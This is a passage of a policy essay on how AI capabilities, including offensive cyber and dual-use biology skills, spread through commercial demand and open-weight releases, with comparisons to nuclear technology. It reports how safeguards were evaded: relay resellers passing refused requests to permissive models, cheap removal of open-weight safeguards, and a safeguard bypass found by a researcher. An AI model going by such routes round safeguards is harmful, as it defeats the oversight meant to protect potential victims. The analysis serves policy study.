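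So far, then, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about integration and measurable economic effects, but the data can't yet confirm a timescale of decades. The executives were looking back on three years when models were mostly much weaker than those of late 2026. They expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, which would be noticeable but hardly transformative.

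The argument is also much stronger for hospitals and banks than for people acting alone, who can skip integration when they use AI, as they can with drones. A fraudster who wants a thousand convincing emails has no regulator to satisfy and can discard the bad ones.

### What demand adds

Efficiency gains and decisions to publish weights would spread AI capabilities to some extent even without a large civilian market. The invented example can help separate their effects from the effect of demand. Suppose that without commercial customers the world's largest training budget would be $10 million instead of $100 million, and that with or without those customers, someone publishes an equivalent model's weights four months after the capability first appears.

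| | Capability first appears | Actor with $100,000 trains it alone | Same actor can download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial market, efficiency threefold a year | now | after 6.3 years | after 0.3 years |
| No commercial market, efficiency threefold a year | after 2.1 years | after 6.3 years | after 2.4 years |
| Commercial market, efficiency sixfold a year | now | after 3.9 years | after 0.3 years |

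If customers' money only enlarges the biggest budget, it makes no difference to a small actor who trains alone. That actor depends on efficiency and reaches the capability after 6.3 years, whether or not anyone else reached it first. For an actor who waits for published weights, the same money brings the capability forward by 2.1 years, because a model must exist before anyone can publish, distil or steal it. Demand and release therefore reinforce each other, and neither accounts for the whole effect.

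The example leaves out governments, which could easily spend $100 million on a model they wanted. Commercial customers probably matter more at today's far larger budgets, because few governments would have approved that much for a technology with no proven market.

Customers also pay for some of the efficiency gains. Spending on video games funded years of progress in graphics chips, and AI companies now spend part of their revenue on better algorithms. If a commercial market alone raised the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to sixfold, the small actor could train a model on its own about 2.4 years sooner. Nobody has measured the real contribution, but it is probably smaller, because universities and governments also pay for research and companies keep many of their advances secret.

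Commercial motives can lead a company to publish its models' weights or to withhold them. The research firm RedMonk, as summarised by @IT, observes that Nvidia's open models help it sell chips, while Alibaba and Google use theirs to attract cloud customers. State policy also matters, since China supports several of its open-weight developers, partly through a fund of about $8 billion. A company that depends on selling access to its models has a reason to withhold the weights, because rivals can host a published model and undercut it. Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor, and Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of their successor, Muse Spark.

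## Do dangerous AI capabilities spread along with the useful ones?

An AI company usually sells the same model to programmers, biologists and people who want help with a letter. Every customer therefore gets all of the model's skills, including dangerous ones, unless the company leaves those out or blocks them. This is harder when the dangerous skill closely resembles one that customers pay for, so it is much harder in cybersecurity than in biology.

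### Can a developer leave the dangerous part out?

Programmers are among AI companies' most valuable customers. They want a model that can read unfamiliar code, work out how a program behaves when it receives unexpected input, and trace a failure to its cause. Finding a security flaw takes the same skills. A programmer who finds a flaw repairs it, while an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Exploits also have a legitimate market, because security teams often need a working one to prove that a flaw is serious.

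Tests of AI models are consistent with an overlap between useful and dangerous capabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* examined an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model was good at both low-level debugging, which software firms pay for, and writing exploits. OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex was one of the two most capable models on cyber tasks early in 2026, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

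An earlier AISI report found that the best models moved from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to some expert-level ones in 2025. Over roughly the same period, their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%. But almost every AI skill improved in those years, so this is weak evidence that better programming caused better hacking. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models with different amounts of programming practice and compare how well they hack.

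Hazardous biology is easier to leave out, because most customers never need it. A developer can remove material on dangerous pathogens from the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several language models from scratch, some on filtered text. The filtered models knew much less about topics related to biological threats and did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore with further training, which makes the method attractive for open-weight models.

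These experimental models had only about 7 billion parameters, while GLM-5.2 has 750 billion, so the result may not hold for the largest models. The filtered models could also still use hazardous information supplied with the question, for instance from a web search, because filtering only removes what a model remembers.

Filtering also hinders biologists the most. Anthropic acknowledges that the information needed for a biological weapon could also help develop a vaccine or a cure, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Blocking requests creates the same problem. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), two researchers asked several models about a chemical treatment that clinical laboratories use to remove human cells from a patient's sample. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but every other model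 answered. A molecular biologist scored answers from two of the open-weight models at 85% and the older Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%.

One question and one grader are not enough to rank the models. But a scientist who keeps getting such refusals has good reason to switch to a model with weaker controls, so legitimate demand can increase the use of the least restricted models.

Filtering a general assistant also does nothing to limit specialised biological models. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Such models can be fairly small, but they also have a small market, and turning a design into a virus requires a laboratory. Mass demand for chatbots therefore does less to spread this capability.

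### How soon do dangerous skills reach open-weight models?

Estimates of the open-weight lag in general capability range from about three months to eight, the upper figure in the earlier AISI report. For cyber skills, the best evidence comes from two government bodies. In July 2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks. The easiest were within a data analyst's ability, and the hardest called for more than ten years' experience. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks, including one in which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), assessed GLM-5.2 separately.

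| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
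| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network attack | none (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | more than 7 months |

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the leading closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the lag of V4-Pro, which did worse on the long attack than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the leaders. AISI treats the simulated networks as the weaker evidence because it has few of them and the results do not show whether a stuck model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or cannot keep a long plan going. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may slightly underestimate them.

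In CAISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall, which suggests that the dangerous skill arrived sooner than the useful ones did on average. The comparison covers only one model, and different tests could reverse the order. Still, neither assessment suggests that open-weight developers hold back cyber skills for safety.

The lag may soon matter more, because in April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI has seen. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would match them between August and November 2026, although AISI warns that its results cannot be used to predict whether they will. In August Z.ai announced that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing,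 according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and alter the model. An August match would fit the early end of the range, but the claim about the model's ability came from Z.ai.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone with $1,000 could make 11 attempts with a Claude model or about 840 with V4-Pro. This advantage is smaller in practice because V4-Pro gets stuck earlier in the attack and repeated failures on a real network would alert its defenders. Extra attempts are more useful for searching published software for flaws, which a person can do on a private computer without alerting anyone.

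The evidence on biology is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models on biology and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of the leading models. Neither source gives an exact lag for biology, and AISI cautions against inferring one from its cyber results.

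Some open-weight models have safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but that it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. However, whoever runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Guerra's team found that doing so was trivial and cheap, and she doubts that developers will ever make safeguards tamper-proof.

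### Does access make a novice more capable?

People who want to commit mass murder rarely have the biological expertise to do it with a pathogen. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who fears that malicious but otherwise average people will gain intelligence by renting a powerful AI model. Researchers call the improvement AI gives over internet access alone "uplift". Trials of uplift can test whether AI supplies the missing expertise, but they cannot measure how many people want to commit mass murder.

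Novices do much better on written biology tests when they can use AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested biology novices on difficult questions and computer-based problems from eight collections, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The study was also small, with one group of ten people who worked with and without AI in turn, and another of 47, most of whom did only one task each.

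One of the collections was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions on how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55 to 61% without human help, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices would have scored higher if they had submitted the models' answers unchanged. Their low scores may therefore reflect inexperience with AI, which is likely to diminish as more people use it at work.

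*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave about half of them access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The others could use only the internet. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory near Boston. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out for themselves which materials to request. The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

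| Share completing the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Expectations were high partly because OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities (METR 2026). The difference between the groups was well within what chance would produce, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, though it cannot rule out a smaller benefit that would still matter if millions of people had access.

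The individual tasks show some sign of such a benefit. With AI, 68.8% of participants grew the cells, compared with 55.3% without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

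The trial gives no sign that modest gains on each step add up to a large gain overall. If AI made each of five independent steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be almost six times as likely to succeed. But for the three core tasks together, the same statistical model estimated that AI made success only 1.32 times as likely, with a similarly wide interval.

How much newer models would help depends partly on why so few participants succeeded. If they lacked manual skill, better advice would help them little. Hong and colleagues found that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that explanation. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later reanalyzed the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and attributed much of the low success rate to the AI models. They looked at the DNA assembly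 task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing any work by hand.

The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct pieces. Many of them had also requested several others, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so more than half failed even with the right plan. Their 41% success rate is still about twice the 21% implied by the original count. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the manual work.

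Rodriguez and colleagues also report that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. This is a reason to expect greater uplift now, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The 2025 trial also didn't test whether participants could find a laboratory, acquire materials or combine the tasks into one project. People with some training might gain more than novices, because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions.

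Danger need not rise in proportion to uplift. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These forecasters had overestimated the success rates in the 2025 trial, so their judgements are only a rough guide.

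The user's own skill matters less in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model with access to a computer can carry out an attack itself, while a biologist has to carry out the model's advice by hand. No human operated the computer during AISI's simulated attacks. A novice with such a model would mainly need a target, some money and the willingness to commit a crime, at least until the model got stuck. Scores for the model alone are therefore a better guide to danger in cybersecurity than in biology, although networks with alert defenders would stop some attacks that succeed in a simulation.

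### What do the records of misuse show?

AI companies can see how customers use their closed models, and some publish cases of misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic released a report on activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, its third such report since March 2025. The cases involved spyware vendors, fraud and propaganda, as well as surveillance by Chinese security services. Anthropic warned that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*).

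*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) lists five biology cases, covering research on making chikungunya virus more transmissible, on bird flu in mammals, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and on toxins. The users were working scientists. Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm, and said it could not show that anyone would use the work for weapons. In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, mainly about planning studies and analysing data. The company's filters kept the researcher from using its more capable models, so the work went ahead on weaker ones.

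The chikungunya case shows how a commercial intermediary can weaken a seller's controls. Anthropic's filter blocked a user's request for help with a grant application linked to a military research institute. The user had reached Claude through a reseller that bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions and passed refused requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator later regained access under new identities. Demand from people Anthropic will not serve keeps such resellers in business, and someone with a harmful purpose can use the same service.

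The scientists in the five cases already had training and colleagues, and probably laboratories, and they used AI to work faster. They were not the sort of people that the uplift trials study. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that users ask for specialised help with one step at a time and rarely ask outright for help with a weapon. Each request may look like ordinary research. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic also found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in a 30-day period. Nobody can turn that number into a rate of misuse without knowing how many biologists use Claude and how many of the 35 efforts were legitimate.

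Such reports are selective, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. A company can only describe the misuse it detects, and it may detect more each year even if misuse doesn't grow, because its filters improve. It also has an interest in appearing vigilant, although evidence that its product helped with dangerous work is bad publicity for a company about to sell shares to the public. The reports don't show much about what would have happened without AI, since a banned scientist may have finished the same work more slowly.

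The largest gap in the evidence concerns open-weight models. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has observed that most documented criminal use of AI involved closed models. Criminals may prefer closed models, which are generally more capable and need no special hardware. But the same pattern could appear if misuse of open-weight models were common and hard to detect. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse closed models and 1,000 misuse open-weight models on their own machines. If investigators identify 10% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, they document 105 cases, of which about 95% involve closed models. RUSI's observation therefore shows that criminals do misuse closed models, but it is poor evidence that open-weight models are safe.

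### Selling a model without its strongest cyber skills

Developers can hardly remove cyber skills from a good programming model, so some restrict who can use those skills. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Ordinary subscribers get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full cyber capabilities. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5 in a similar way and sells Claude Fable 5 more widely, with safeguards that also block many questions about dual-use biology.

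This arrangement lets a company earn money from a dangerous model without giving every customer its dangerous capabilities. Companies can also sort customers by behaviour, as Anthropic did when it confined suspicious accounts to older models. Giving approved biologists access could reduce the harm from wrongful refusals. Google DeepMind plans to offer trusted access to its leading models through a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity. The British government is putting £100 million into the laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to the Hindustan Times.

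Restricted access still depends on the company telling good customers from bad ones and on its filters working. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from 2025 models despite their safeguards. Filters have become stricter since then, as the bede.im researchers found. Registration is better than a filter at stopping anonymous criminals, but it might not have stopped the scientists in Anthropic's report, who had real credentials.

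Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 applied the same idea temporarily. Vetted security partners could evaluate the model first, and then everyone got the same access. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open-weight models with leading cyber skills. His company sells a competing product, but the problem he raised is real, because restrictions on a closed model lose much of their value once an open-weight model can do the same things. If the lag AISI measured also held for GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model would match its cyber skills between January and April 2027.

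## How far does the comparison between AI and nuclear technology hold?

People who compare AI with nuclear technology may mean bombs, power stations or the know-how to enrich uranium, which have spread in different ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some concern physicists' secrecy before the first bomb, and others concern deterrence, inspections or the safety of power stations. Power reactors and enrichment matter most for understanding the effect of civilian demand, because reactors have civilian customers and enrichment can turn their fuel into bomb material.

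| | Nuclear weapons | Power reactors | Enrichment know-how | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyers** | No open market | Governments and utilities in 31 countries | Governments and a few fuel companies | Over a billion people, plus firms and governments |
| **Private money** | Almost none | Some, but state loans decide many sales | Some, after decades of state funding | Most of it |
| **Cost of copying** | New bomb fuel for every weapon | About $6.5 billion per reactor in Bangladesh | Plans are cheap, but a working plant takes years | Almost nothing for the file, though running it takes chips |
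| **Physical chokepoints** | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Reactor fuel, which few countries make | Few for a basic centrifuge | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| **Direction of cost** | No mass market to lower it | No clear fall | Down, as ordinary machine tools improve | Down three- to fourfold a year for a given capability, but up for the leading models |
| **Distinguishability** | High | Fairly high, with inspections | Low | Low |
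| **Ease of detection** | High for a test, low for a stored warhead | High | Low for a small secret plant | High for a large data centre, very low for a copied model |
| **Speed of spread** | Nine states have them after 81 years | 31 countries run them after 72 years | Decades | Months |

On most points of comparison, AI is closest to enrichment know-how. The poorest match is the bomb, which many people think of first. With both AI and enrichment, the same equipment serves civilian and harmful purposes, a small operation is hard to spot, and general technical progress keeps making the capability easier to acquire. The similarity is not very reassuring, since Kemp concluded that a competent state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help.

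### Copying, demand and drawing a line

AI differs from nuclear technology in how little it costs to copy. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, explains that training a leading model takes months of work and millions of dollars, but a competitor who obtains a copy can reuse it at negligible extra cost. Nuclear secrets have leaked too, but Pakistan still had six years of engineering to do after Khan stole centrifuge plans, whereas a file of model weights is the finished product. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) finds no obvious nuclear parallel to publishing model weights, and *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) names speed of spread as the key difference between the two technologies.

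AI customers also have a more direct interest in the dangerous part of the technology than electricity customers do. Enrichment typically accounts for no more than 5% of the cost of electricity, according to *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (Acton, 2016), so households would hardly notice a cheaper process or a rule that limited enrichment plants to a few operators. The commercial return on a new process is also uncertain. An American laser enrichment programme ended in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion in spending. AI customers pay directly for skill at reading and repairing code, which overlaps heavily with skill at breaking into computers. Restricting the second skill would take away much of what they are buying, so AI firms have more reason to resist.

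Whether peaceful and dangerous uses of a technology can be told apart depends partly on what governments agree to. RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* argues that the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear uses came out of long negotiations, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where it lay. For example, uranium counts as highly enriched above 20% because states agreed on that threshold.

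The United States tried to draw a comparable line for AI in January 2025. Its export rules would have covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the next administration withdrew them in May (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Uranium enriched to 20% is as close to weapon-grade now as it was in 1960, but a compute threshold would have needed constant revision. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take only an eighth as many two years later.

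### Are chips the counterpart of uranium?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should track advanced chips and secure model weights much as they do fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. They expect the superpowers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any dangerous AI project. Non-proliferation is meant to keep powerful AI from terrorists, which is in every government's interest. Governments would record where high-end chips are and prevent smuggling, developers would guard their weights, and AI companies would refuse malicious requests, as DNA suppliers are supposed to.

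*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in every industry, not itself a weapon. It says AI might make it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, but so would having more people with physics doctorates, and nobody regulates those degrees like weapons.

Hendrycks and his co-authors have a good answer to part of this objection. Inspectors account for a power reactor's fuel even though the reactor is not a weapon. The comparison with doctorates is also weak for cyberattacks, because a model can carry out some of the work itself. Britain's AISI and the American CAISI jointly tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven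 times in ten, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. AI's generality is still an obstacle to control, because far more people have a legitimate reason to own AI chips than enriched uranium.

The commentary's central objection is that AI has no excludable input, meaning an essential input that a few suppliers can keep from everyone else. According to the commentary, TSMC in Taiwan does make most of the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have got advanced chips into China, Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms can partly make up for weaker hardware.

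Judged only by the number of suppliers, chips look at least as controllable as nuclear equipment. Sastry and colleagues report that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes the two technologies as more different than alike, but agrees that both bombs and large models require finite physical inputs. The barriers around centrifuges eroded, as those around chips may if rivals catch up. Much of what nuclear controls achieved was delay, as with North Korea, which needed 20 to 25 years to get a bomb.

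AI controls probably delay the spread of a capability for much less time than nuclear controls do. Suppose they leave an actor with a tenth of the chips it needs to train a particular model. If the compute required halves every eight months, better algorithms will close that gap in about 2.2 years. A state with a tenth of the uranium it needs for a bomb can't close its gap this way, because better design can reduce the minimum only so far. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute may influence when a capability spreads more than whether it does.

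Chips are also harder to track than uranium. They are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with the detectors used for nuclear material, and many nuclear inspection methods do not work on them. But chips can be counted, so an auditor can notice when some are missing. IAEA safeguards rely on the same principle. Copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so an audit finds nothing missing. Weights therefore have to be protected as secrets, and the record on nuclear secrets is poor. Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

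AI Frontiers' remaining argument is that the value of nuclear weapons is binary, while the value of AI is continuous. A single crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner, whereas an old AI model is just less capable than a new one. Kimi K3's results fit this description. In 41 tests of exploiting flaws in a web browser's code engine, it never succeeded in running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes.

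If capability rises gradually with compute, stopping half of the smuggled chips does some good, whereas stopping half of the smuggled uranium does none if the rest is enough for a bomb. But limiting an attacker to a somewhat weaker model gives little protection when the attacker can try again. At Kimi K3's one-in-ten success rate, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt with the best closed models. On a real network, repeated failures would probably alert the defenders.

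On balance, chips are a reasonable counterpart to fissile material for training the largest models, but a poor one for running a model that has already been published. Suppose inspectors track a million data-centre chips and lose one in a thousand. The missing 1,000 chips are far fewer than the tens of thousands or more that developers use to train a leading model, but they could run up to 125 copies of Kimi K3, which needs at least eight chips per copy. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that open models good enough for crime and most military purposes would undermine any control on the most advanced hardware. The short lag between the leading models and open-weight ones has since made that warning more persuasive.

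### The customer who rents a model

Miller found that two political restraints kept most countries with nuclear power stations from building weapons. Their programmes were easier to watch, and they depended on foreign suppliers. A hypothetical case can help test whether these restraints apply to AI. Two software-security firms in Lisbon use AI to look for flaws in their clients' programs. One rents Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while the other downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on its own machines. At each firm, an employee secretly starts using the model to break into other companies' networks.

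Anthropic can monitor the first firm's requests more closely than inspectors can watch a reactor, because every use passes through its computers. It may still miss the misuse, since breaking into a client's system with permission looks much like breaking into a stranger's. If Anthropic notices, it can close the account at once, whereas a reactor keeps running after its supplier withdraws, at least until the fuel is spent.

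Governments can use the same dependence, as the United States showed in June 2026. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help attackers. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic had released Fable 5 and the less widely available Mythos 5, the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not quickly sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. International access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

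National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes what it calls the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The weights never left the United States, so officials were treating remote use as an export.

The Lisbon firm would have lost its service overnight, but it would have suffered much less than Taiwan would have without reactor fuel. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, and competitors were selling similar ones. The firm might need days to adapt its software to a new supplier, whereas a country cannot replace half of its electricity so easily. The seller therefore has leverage only over capabilities that no available alternative offers. Because open-weight models lag by roughly three to eight months, these are mostly recent advances.

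A cut-off also makes the next one less effective, because customers prepare for it. After the June directive, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation, where the possibility of the United States denying GPS in a crisis helped persuade Europe to build its own system, despite decades of alliance. By contrast, cheap American reactor fuel helped make Sweden dependent on a foreign supplier. Dependence on hosted AI can restrain customers in the same way only if they consider it good value and expect it to stay available.

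### The customer who keeps a copy

The second Lisbon firm has no supplier watching its requests. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American test. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also warns that anyone who removes such safeguards can share the altered version. Moonshot, the model's developer, cannot switch off the firm's copy. It could sue if it learned that the firm had breached the licence. But after reports that military users had adopted Meta's open-weight models despite a ban in the licence, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concluded that legal terms offer little practical security once weights are public.

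A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, but model weights can be used indefinitely. Moonshot could withhold its next model, and the firm's current one would gradually fall behind. That would matter much less to the employee than to a business competing for clients, because the employee's targets may leave old flaws unrepaired for years.

The firm still depends on hardware. If it rents its chips, the hosting company might notice something odd, but if it owns them, no outside company is involved after the purchase. The firm is then like a country with a finished enrichment plant and its own uranium mine, and neither of Miller's restraints has much effect on such a country.

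*Beyond the Binary* proposes a compromise for the most capable models, in which only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights. This would exclude most criminals, but a single leak would defeat it. If 1,000 institutions each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights in a given year, there would be a 63% chance of at least one leak that year. One leaked copy of a model can supply everybody, whereas a thief who robs a research reactor gets only the uranium stored there.

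### Which lessons transfer?

Hatz argues that critics who list the differences between AI and nuclear technology overlook much of the comparison's purpose. It provides concepts such as deterrence, draws attention to past mistakes and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if the two technologies are not very alike. This justifies using the comparison for ideas, but a restraint works only where its mechanism exists. Suppliers' leverage over nuclear customers, for example, depended on fuel that the customers could not copy.

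Miller's fairly reassuring findings about power reactors therefore apply at most to hosted AI, not to open-weight models, and only while hosted models can do something important that freely available ones cannot. Even for hosted models, the comparison needs care because Miller studied governments, which have power grids and alliances at stake and so have more to lose than a criminal whose account is under a false name.

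The tracking and inspection used for nuclear material could carry over to the chips in large data centres. This would work only if the supply of advanced chips stayed concentrated and engineers found a reliable way to locate chips, which are not radioactive. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes international oversight modelled on the IAEA, in which chips would produce routine records and inspectors would investigate further when something seemed wrong. It also warns that restricting open models without such oversight would push users towards less visible models.

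The politics of controlling AI chips may be as difficult as the engineering. According to Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of nuclear energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The United States and China now hold about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, so other countries could see a chip-control scheme the same way.

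Controlling either chips or weights can still be useful when a harmful project needs both. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes this point about using AI to automate banned AI research, which under most plausible rules would require both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model. Once the weights are published, getting the chips is the only one of these obstacles left, and it is a small one if the project needs only a few.

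Engineers may be able to make weights more like reactor fuel, so that a customer could own a working copy and still depend on the supplier. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes encrypted weights that only an authorised chip can unlock, and chips made by the company Taalas with a single model permanently built in. But these methods protect only the models whose developers choose to use them, and a company that publishes weights to attract cloud customers has little reason to do so. They also can't protect models whose weights have already been published.

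The research reactors of the 1950s and 1960s provide the lesson that applies to AI with the fewest conditions. Exporters could recover much of the weapon-grade fuel they had sent abroad because each shipment had a known recipient and the fuel could not be copied. A developer who publishes dangerous model weights cannot recall them, so any check on what the model can do has to come before release.

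## Can controls or defences keep up once a technology has a mass market?

In the 1990s the American government tried to control exports of encryption and fast computers while civilian demand for both was growing around the world. The controls slowed the spread of these products for a while, but the government eventually stopped restricting most of them.

### Encryption and fast computers

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law treated it as a munition because armies and spies had long been its main users. Then banks, software firms and online shops began to need it. The government let firms export mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key from an export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using his institute's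 spare computers. By January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed three and a half hours to find another, so a foreign bank had little reason to buy such a product.

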